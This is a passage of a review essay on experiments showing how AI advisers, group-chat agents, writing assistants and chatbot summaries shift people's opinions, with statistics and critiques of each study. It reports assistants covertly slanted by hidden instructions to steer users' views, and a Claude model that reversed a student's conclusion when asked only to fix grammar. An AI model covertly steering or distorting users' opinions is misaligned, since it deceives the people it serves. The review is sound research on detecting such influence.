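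ln [P(A) / P(S)] = b + ln 2 × (w₁ × own + w₂ × human + w₃ × AI)

A is appendicitis and S is sigmoid diverticulitis. "Own" is +1 if the symptom points to A and −1 if it points to S. "Human" is the number of human advisers who chose A minus the number who chose S, "AI" is the same difference for AI advisers, and b is a general leaning toward A. Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly gives each source a weight of 1. A higher weight means they rely on a source too much, and a lower one too little.

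Zhong and colleagues used the confidence ratings to estimate weights of 1.41 for participants' own information, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice. The general leaning, b, was 0.14.

Suppose the symptom points to A and two advisers choose S. One doubling in favour of A and two in favour of S leave odds of 1 to 2, so the probability of A is 0.33. If the advisers are human, the fitted weights (leaving out b) give ln 2 × (1.41 − 2 × 1.00) = −0.41, which is a probability of 0.40. If they are AI systems, the weights give ln 2 × (1.41 − 2 × 0.87) = −0.23, or 0.44. The same calculation for other cases gives these probabilities for the disease that the symptom points to:

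| Advisers | Bayes' rule | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agrees with the symptom | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One disagrees | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Two disagree | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Three disagree | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Participants thus relied too much on the symptom when either a human or an AI adviser disagreed with it, and slightly more when the adviser was an AI. The average difference between the weights they gave to human and AI advice was statistically significant, but at 0.13 it was small compared with the differences between people. The weight that individuals gave to human advice had a standard deviation of about 0.84.

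Participants' choices showed the same preference. When an adviser agreed with the symptom, participants followed the symptom 84% of the time if that adviser was human and 78% if it was an AI. The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced, with the symptom and one adviser disagreeing with two advisers of the other kind. Participants then followed the symptom 69% of the time if the adviser who agreed with it was human and 57% if it was an AI. When the symptom and two advisers all agreed, participants followed the symptom 89% of the time, whether the advisers were human or AI.

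Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight participants gave to human advice to normative influence, because accuracy cannot justify preferring one of two equally accurate sources. This stretches the term, since normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense requires someone whose approval is at stake, and these participants were answering online about invented colleagues they would never meet. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), a paper about conformity among AI models, names publicness, evaluation and continuing relationships as sources of normative pressure, none of which Zhong and colleagues varied in their experiment.

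At least two other explanations are possible. Participants may have doubted that the AI clinicians were as accurate as the human ones, despite the instructions, which gave the accuracy figure only once. Zhong and colleagues accept that human advice may have seemed more valid. They also suggest that people may have regarded several AI advisers as a single entity. Two advisers who always give the same answer provide no more evidence than one, so in the worked example their advice would only offset the evidence from the symptom, leaving a probability of 0.50. People who partly suspected this would give AI advice less weight even if they didn't want anyone's approval.

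Zhong and colleagues' second experiment, with 50 participants and 72 cases, fits the first of these explanations. The advisers now differed in accuracy, and a bar chart showed the figures in every case. Participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, 0.30, and their own information 0.72. Repeating the figures could have removed any doubt about the AI's accuracy, but it is less clear why it would remove a wish for human approval. However, participants handled this version badly, choosing the likelier disease 68% of the time both when its probability was 0.56 and when it was 0.99. People who struggle this much with the numbers may not show a small preference even if they have one.

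Participants considered the advisers' accuracy as well as their number. Each case had either three human advisers and one AI, or three AIs and one human. Participants followed the majority about 75% of the time when it was more accurate than the single adviser, but less than a third of the time when it was less accurate. Whether the majority was human or AI made no difference.

### Identical opinions and social exclusion

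In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) found the opposite preference among 354 adults in South Korea. Participants made eight judgments on ten-point scales, such as how many blue shapes an image contained or how fast-paced an artwork seemed. After each judgment, they saw four opinions and could revise their answer. The opinions were numerically identical for everyone, but 167 participants saw them under the names and logos of well-known AI services, and 187 saw them under common Korean names with a person icon.

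The researchers measured how much closer people moved to the average of the four opinions, M:

conformity = (|before − M| − |after − M|) / (|before − M| + |after − M|)

Someone who moves from 4 to 6 when the average is 7.2 scores (3.2 − 1.2) / (3.2 + 1.2) = 0.45. Someone who doesn't move scores 0, and someone who moves away from the average scores below 0. On this index, conformity was 0.05 higher for AI opinions than for human ones, and 0.11 higher for questions with a measurable answer than for subjective ones. The difference between conformity to AI and to humans did not vary reliably between the two types of question, though an exploratory comparison found it only when people counted shapes, a task that suits a computer.

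Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to discount a machine's advice and "algorithm appreciation" for the tendency to prefer it. The task and the presentation of the advice probably explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Zhong and colleagues' participants read about an unnamed "AI clinician", while the Korean participants saw brands they knew and may have used. Timing could also matter, because the Korean data come from late 2025 and early 2026, whereas the ethics approval number of Zhong and colleagues' first experiment suggests it was planned in 2021, before ChatGPT.

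The Korean participants also completed a questionnaire about how often other people ignored or excluded them. Those with higher scores conformed less to AI opinions, by 0.07 on the index for each additional point. Conformity to human opinions was almost unrelated to exclusion (a change of −0.001 per point). The pattern was the same for loneliness.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people treat AI more as a source of information than as a partner in a relationship. On their account, excluded people look for acceptance, and AI loses influence over them because it cannot offer acceptance. But if AI opinions worked only as evidence, feeling excluded should not change their influence. Exclusion should instead increase conformity to people, who can offer acceptance. The researchers had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions, and they suggest that a name and an icon gave participants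 too little reason to hope for a connection.

The result is also a correlation. The study did not randomly assign participants to feel excluded, and those who felt excluded may have differed from the others in how much they trusted or used AI. An experiment that made a random half of its participants feel left out, for example in an online game, would be a better test.

### How many AI advisers help

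Several advisers can be better than one because they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With five advisers, it is right 84% of the time. These gains shrink if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, and disappear if they are all copies of one another.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people benefit from such panels. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and gave each person 50 cases of one kind, asking them to predict whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered once, read the AI advice, and answered again. In the main experiment, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was a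 decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of simple tests) that was right in 35 of the 50 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the tree's reasons in ordinary language. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers did better than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

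People relied on the advice much more when the panel was unanimous. The table shows how participants with three advisers responded when most or all of the panel disagreed with their first answer. The last two columns cover cases in which that first answer was correct and the majority was wrong.

| Task | Switched to the majority: unanimous panel | Switched to the majority: split panel | Kept a correct answer: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer: split panel |
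|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, participants abandoned a correct answer about four times in five when all three systems wrongly contradicted it. Deferring to the systems when they all agreed was generally sensible, because they were usually right in those cases.

When one member of a panel of five dissented, the share of participants who switched to the majority also fell, from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. When the panel split three to two, accuracy did not improve after the advice, and Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people.

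This resembles Asch's finding that an ally frees people to disagree, but it may only reflect the weaker evidence a split panel provides. If the advisers' errors are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the odds that the panel's answer is correct are about 69 to 1 when all five agree and about 13 to 1 when four agree and one dissents. Even someone immune to social pressure should therefore be less confident in the majority's answer when the panel is split. Asch could separate pressure from evidence by using a dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba could not do this because their questions had only two possible answers, so any system that broke with the majority supported the participant's own view. The researchers also did not control when the systems disagreed, and the cases that split the panels may have been harder.

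Tsuchiya and Baba argue that panels exert both informational and normative influence. Several participants described pressure, including one who wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." But when all participants were asked whether the AI felt pushy, their average answers were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and ratings were not consistently higher for larger panels. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance with that many comparisons.

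In a further experiment with 88 people, the researchers gave the three advisers photographs of human faces, names and a conversational tone. Participants became neither more accurate nor more reliant on the advice. If people wanted the approval of advisers that seemed human, the human-like features should have increased their conformity. One participant complained that "The third agent, William, felt a bit pushy", and in the income task those who felt more pressure from the human-like panel switched their answers more often. A few people may therefore respond to such pressure without changing the average.

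### Majorities and dissenters in a group chat

AI agents in a group chat can keep arguing, whereas advisers normally give their opinion and leave the decision to the user. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 adults from the United Kingdom and the United States into chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each participant discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion on a slider from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

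The software assigned the agents their positions after the participant first answered. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two agreed. In a third condition, one agent opposed the participant in the first two rounds, two did in the next and three did in the last.

On factual claims, people who faced three opposing agents moved furthest from their starting position. By the end, they had moved about one standard deviation further than those who watched dissent spread, and three quarters of a standard deviation further than those who faced a single opponent. Of the people who faced three opponents, 24% moved consistently toward the agents' position, 17% moved consistently away from it, and 59% moved in both directions. At some point, 46% changed sides, compared with 26% of those who faced one opponent and 37%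 of those who watched dissent spread. With about 40 people per condition, these differences in how many changed sides could be due to chance.

Participants who faced three opponents also read more arguments. If each agent posted once per round, participants in the majority condition read 12 opposing messages, those who watched dissent spread read seven, and those with one opponent read four. Some of the extra movement may therefore be a response to the additional reasons. No condition had three agents take the same side with only one explaining why.

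In Lee and Lee's experiment, opinions on values moved little in any condition, and only 9 to 12% of participants changed sides. Human groups can shift opinions much more on questions without a correct answer, as Franzen and Mader's experiment with political opinions showed. This difference would fit with people exerting normative influence and chatbots not doing so. However, Lee and Lee's participants had recorded an opinion before they encountered opposing views, and this kind of commitment reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. They also did not have to answer aloud in front of a group, unlike Franzen and Mader's participants.

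Other evidence suggests that people do conform to machines. Lee and Lee cite experiments by Song and colleagues in which people felt more pressure, and often changed their position, when several agents expressed the same opinion. The effect was strongest with three agents.

Lee and Lee also asked people to rate their own compliance and conversion. The averages were 2.2 for compliance and 4.6 for conversion, and neither depended on the pattern of agreement among the agents. Most participants apparently did not feel they had misstated their views. These self-ratings are weak evidence, since Asch's subjects underestimated how often they had yielded.

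Moscovici linked majorities with compliance, but thought that a consistent minority makes people think harder and can convert them. Lee and Lee see signs of this in the chats with one dissenting agent, where 33% of participants moved consistently toward that agent's position on factual claims, compared with 24% in the chats with three opponents. That is a difference of about four people. The last measurement also came minutes after the first, too soon to tell whether anyone's belief had really changed.

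Many participants wondered whether the agents were independent. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee's shorter paper on the experiment, reports that repetitive or scripted agreement made people suspect the agents were coordinated and sometimes made them hold their original opinion more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Their suspicion was justified, because one model wrote all the messages and the researchers had decided which agents would agree.

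### Watching an AI change sides

An AI agent can also influence people by appearing to change its mind. Sasaki and Inaba assigned 480 people in Japan to text chats in which an agent running on GPT-4.1 encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. A control group chatted only with this agent. The other participants were joined by a second agent called Yuu, which the first agent also tried to persuade. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions, the software changed Yuu's instructions at the third of five turns, and Yuu started to agree. In another condition, Yuu never agreed.

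Yuu came to agree in two conditions and held out in another. In one of the conditions where Yuu came to agree, and in the one where it held out, participants first chatted with Yuu for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Among these participants, attitudes toward eating well improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu came to agree than when it held out.

The control group, which had no second agent, improved by 0.36 points more than people who saw Yuu stay sceptical. People who chatted with Yuu first and then saw it agree improved by only about 0.27 points more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the opening chat, people who saw Yuu agree improved no more than the control group. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a sceptical agent reduces people's improvement than that a persuaded one increases it.

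Participants later rated their acceptance of the advice in each of their own messages, and these ratings rose sharply at the turn when Yuu began to agree. Some of this rise was probably recovery, since Yuu's doubts had kept their acceptance below that of the control group for the first two turns. Yuu's messages also contained reasons for and against the advice, and participants may have responded to those.

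The effect of the opening chat is harder to explain as a response to evidence. The chat was not about food, yet after seeing Yuu agree, people who had chatted with it improved by 0.43 points more than people who had not. They may have come to like Yuu and wanted to keep agreeing with it, which would be close to normative influence. They may also have found Yuu more believable after getting to know it, or the chat may have made them think about their own bad habits, because the software chose the topic on which they had rated themselves lowest. Thinking about habits cannot be enough, since people who had the same chat with a Yuu that did not agree improved least.

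An experiment could separate liking from credibility by keeping the opening chat and varying whether Yuu would see the participant's final answer. If people agreed with Yuu more when it would see their answer than when they answered in private, they would be complying with a machine. The experiment could also tell some participants that they would meet Yuu again. People in these earlier experiments dealt with the agents for a single session, but mixed groups of people and AI agents that interact repeatedly can form shared conventions.

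## How writing assistants change what people say

Writing assistants supply the words people use to state their own opinions, whereas the advisers and chat agents in the last section gave people an opinion to respond to. An assistant may finish a sentence as someone types, polish a draft or turn a few notes into a paragraph. If it favours one side of a question, the finished text may lean that way, and the writer may come to agree with that side.

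### From the suggestion to the text

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to demonstrate both effects on a public issue. It asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model made by OpenAI. Hidden instructions made the model praise social media for one group and criticise social media for the other. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear in grey after their last word. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or keep typing.

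A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants who wrote unaided argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

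One possible reason is that accepting a sentence takes less effort than writing one, and online participants who earn a fixed fee have an incentive to finish quickly. The text of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Convenience probably explains some of the effect, although people chose their own pace and the quick writers may have differed in other ways. But even the slower writers shifted, and few participants relied entirely on the assistant. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, accepted 11.5% whole, and combined their own words with the assistant's in the rest.

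For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant to learn what writers were thinking as suggestions appeared. The researchers replayed each person's session and paused it to ask about particular moments. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

People usually begin writing by searching their memory for something to say, but the interviewees had barely started when the assistant suggested a complete sentence. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one recalled. They began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought, and weak agreement was enough for them to accept it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they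 "weren't wrong". People often reworded the sentences they accepted or added examples from their own lives, which made the text sound more like them but kept the main idea of each suggestion. Two participants eventually trusted the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. In the logs, participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading its suggestions.

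Even rejected suggestions could influence the text. Two interviewees who disagreed with the assistant wrote rebuttals, so they still discussed the points it had suggested. In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in someone's essay were 3.97 times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it, and 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words the person had typed. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already written, so someone who began a sentence about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between the two assistants is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with family.

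### From the text to the writer's attitude

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media is good for society. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. In these answers, the standardised difference from the unaided group was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In the opinions expressed in the posts, it was about 0.5. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the assistants changed what people wrote more than what they thought.

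The researchers waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people can be harder to sway once they have recorded an opinion, as Deutsch and Gerard found. These recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used, so they were an imperfect measure of participants' original opinions.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a team that included Jakesch, later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. A control group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A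 third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on other subjects to disguise the study's purpose.

People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. An average shift of half a point is equivalent to every second person moving one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing in this experiment may well have been less favourable to testing than average at the start. If so, prior agreement with the AI is a less plausible explanation for their final attitudes.

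The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, which shows that the way people encounter the arguments matters. The arguments may still have persuaded them, because people may have skimmed the list, whereas they saw the suggestions one at a time, as continuations of a sentence they were already writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, to give them time to forget their earlier answers. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the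 assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' attitudes moved toward the AI's, while the control group's did not change.

Compliance is an unlikely explanation for these shifts. Participants did not answer in front of a group, and the unrelated questions in the first experiment made it harder to guess what the researchers hoped to find. However, the experiments measured attitudes only shortly after the task, so people may have returned to their old opinions within days.

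### How writing might persuade the writer

The simplest explanation for the change in attitudes is that the suggestions contained arguments people had not considered. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole change, because participants' posts were slanted from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build up gradually. This objection is weak because accepting a slanted sentence changes the text at once, whatever the writer believes, so the slant is little evidence of when or how people changed their minds.

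Jakesch and colleagues also considered normative influence. Most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable, but their comments did not suggest that they felt obliged to agree with it. The researchers had presented it as a tool, without a name or personality.

People may also persuade themselves by putting a view into words. In an interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci described three ways this could happen. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their words conflict with their beliefs, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. In self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do, so someone unsure about standardised tests might read their own favourable essay and conclude that they support the tests. The third possibility is biased scanning, in which thinking about one side of a question makes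 that side's arguments easier to remember.

Experiments without AI can help to choose between these explanations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports on one with nearly 4,900 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, experimenters told some students to write an essay in favour of raising tuition fees, which students generally oppose, and gave others a choice about writing it. A control group wrote about a neutral subject. Students who argued for higher fees ended up less opposed to them than the control group, but being free to refuse made no difference.

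Dissonance theory predicts that choice matters, because students who had to write the essay could blame the experimenter for the conflict between their words and their beliefs. The result is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, since an essay written on someone else's orders is weak evidence of the writer's own opinion. Biased scanning fits better, because students have to think of arguments for higher fees whether or not they chose the task.

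Critics replied that the experiment had not fully removed choice. Students who had to write the essay rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt some dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) points out that several earlier studies reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that students with strong opinions may have felt less free and also been harder to persuade. Dissonance remains a possible explanation, but the evidence that writing an argument can shift the writer's attitude is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

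Self-persuasion could also affect people who accept no suggestions, because they may still write in their own words about ideas the assistant raised. Researchers could test this by showing the same suggestions to people who are typing something unrelated. If their attitudes moved as much as those of people writing about the issue, reading the suggestions would be enough to explain the change.

### Why warnings failed

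Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people whose opinion the assistant shared thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among people it disagreed with, 30% thought so, but only about 20% believed it had influenced their argument.

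Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the influence if they knew about the bias, since similar warnings have helped against misinformation. In their second experiment, warning some participants before the task did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about the bias immediately afterwards.

Accounts of the warning's wording differ. Dolan describes a warning about the assistant's bias, but Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also describes one about possible misinformation, and Science News likens the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a one-sided argument can be accurate, so someone who checks it only for errors will find nothing wrong. A warning about bias is more relevant, but people still can't tell from it which of their thoughts came from the assistant or how far to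 correct for them. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions.

Mor Naaman, another member of the team, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This resembles the commitment that made Deutsch and Gerard's subjects more independent. But the AI may still influence the final text if the writer then prefers its version.

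### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in the experiments above. Ordinary assistants can have a latent bias, a slant that nobody asked for and that arises from training. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of this bias in political writing. Across three of its five studies, 2,939 people in the United Kingdom wrote paragraphs with and without AI. In two of these studies, 11,091 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

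In the main study, run in mid-2025, each of 1,501 writers responded to three political statements, such as a proposal for mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and their own.

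Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in 21%.

To measure how AI changed readers' impressions, Röttger and colleagues compared the two paragraphs by each writer. They included the writer's edits and left out the cases in which the writer had preferred their own version. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers were more likely to think them well educated and well paid. The researchers separately asked writers how acceptable they would find various changes:

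| How the AI paragraph changed readers' impressions | Change (0–100 scale) | How acceptable writers found such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seemed more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seemed clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Writing seemed more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer's opinion seemed more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

AI also made writers seem more alike in confidence. The standard deviation of their perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because AI raised the scores of those who had sounded unsure. Writers near the bottom of the range gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since a paragraph that happens to get harsh raters will tend to score lower than its replacement. But chance alone would not have reduced the overall spread.

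The three models had almost the same average effect, between 8.6 and 8.8 points across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100. The effect varied more with how much material writers supplied, averaging 10.5 points when the model received only a rating, 6.0 when it improved a complete paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that AI makes people's opinions less definite. They asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote unaided.

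The two results may be compatible, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study always gave the model at least a rating of their opinion, which it could express more forcefully. A person who only asks a chatbot for an essay about money and happiness gives it no opinion to express, so it may discuss both sides. The study of money and happiness was also small, and its participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Those without a strong opinion may have used it more, and might have written neutral essays without it.

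AI models can change a writer's argument even when asked only to correct grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues gave AI models 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A version of Claude, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also removed the word "perhaps". A writer who expects only grammar corrections could easily miss both changes.

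### Disclaimers, prompts and reranking

Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues tested with 669 new writers whether knowing about this effect would lead people to reject the AI's paragraphs. Some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and writers seem less open to changing their views. Others read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and others read about all four effects. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

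Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept these distortions. The notice described a general tendency, and a writer can believe it without seeing that the paragraph on their screen is an example. A stronger test would show people how readers had interpreted their two paragraphs. The experiment also had only 154 to 185 writers in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

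The researchers next tried to change the AI's output. In a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the models worked from bullet points, the input that had produced the largest increase in perceived extremity. Without intervention, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers first tried a 113-word instruction that described this tendency to the model and asked it to preserve the writer's position. The increase was still 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

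Reranking worked better. In this method, the AI writes several versions and a second system chooses among them. Röttger and colleagues used the reader ratings from their main study to train two reward models, which are models that predict how people will rate a text. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place a paragraph the writer had composed alone. For each of ten AI versions, the system then calculated

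d = |AI paragraph − 50| − |writer's own paragraph − 50|

The system compared how extreme each AI version would seem with how extreme the writer's own version would seem. It multiplied the size of the difference by 0.688 if the AI version would seem more extreme and by 0.448 if it would seem more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate. It then chose the version with the lowest result.

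If the writer's own paragraph would score 70, it is 20 points from neutral. An AI version at 80 is 30 points from neutral, so d is 10 and the penalty is 6.9. A version at 58 is only 8 points from neutral, so d is −12 and the penalty is 5.4. The system picks the second version even though it is further from the writer's position. The formula also doesn't account for which side a paragraph takes, since 30 and 70 are equally far from neutral, so keeping to the writer's side depends on the AI following the bullet points.

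Reranking reduced the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The increase in how confident and clear they seemed also shrank by about 27%. Readers tended to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so selecting less extreme paragraphs also meant selecting ones that seemed less confident and clear.

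Röttger and colleagues think this probably explains why fewer writers preferred the AI version. Another possibility is that asking for ten versions at once produced weaker paragraphs. A comparison group that received one of the ten at random would help tell these explanations apart. If the researchers are right, companies that compete for users have little reason to adopt the method.

### Effects on readers

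Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the altered impressions affected how readers behaved. In one study, 802 readers received 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and decided how much to send to the writer. They were told that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another study, 7,996 readers rated their opinions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the writer's side on a 100-point scale, and readers may in turn pass these opinions on.

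Both effects were larger when the AI version differed more from the writer's own. For the pairs that readers had rated most differently, the AI version's advantage was 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. For the most similar pairs, it was 0.58 pence in trust, with no significant advantage in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues infer from this that the distortions themselves increase trust and persuasion. However, they did not randomly assign how much the AI changed a paragraph, and it made the largest changes where the writer's own version was weak. Readers may have just been more impressed by better paragraphs. The measure of distortion also averaged 20 impressions, including clarity and informativeness, so the result does not show that seeming more extreme made anyone more persuasive.

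### Conformity, convenience or better expression

People who accept an assistant's argument against their earlier view are conforming in the broad sense, even if they feel no pressure, because they have changed a statement to match someone else's. The experiments with slanted assistants fit this description. Röttger and colleagues' main study fits it less well, because the AI was meant to express the writer's opinion and had no assigned position. Writers in that study came to sound more like one another but did not necessarily agree more.

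Convenience can't fully explain why writers chose the AI's version. They had already written a paragraph of their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no writing, although leaving it unedited did save some effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, or about a third of all comparisons between the two, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. On average, the AI's paragraphs were therefore a poorer guide to what the writers thought, even though writers often felt that they were a better one. The writers could still be right in some cases, since someone who knows what they think but struggles to write may recognise their opinion in a paragraph they could not have produced.

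Alternatively, reading the AI's paragraph may have changed some writers' opinions. They rated their agreement before they saw it, so a paragraph that matched their new opinion would look inaccurate against the old rating. Asking them to rate their agreement again afterwards, and once more a few weeks later, would show whether the paragraph misrepresented their beliefs or changed them.

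## How chatbot answers and conversations move opinions

Writing assistants influence people who are already composing a text, but many other people only ask a chatbot a question and read the answer. They may ask what happened in a strike, how a voting system works or whether they were right to shout at a friend. A chatbot can shift their opinions by what it emphasises, by arguing with them or by agreeing with them, and some people come to treat it as an authority.

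### Accurate summaries that lean one way

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether people looking for facts about a historical event get a slanted account. They gave 1,912 people in the United States summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

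Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher without taking a side. For two more groups, the researchers told GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal or a conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

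| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Standardised difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
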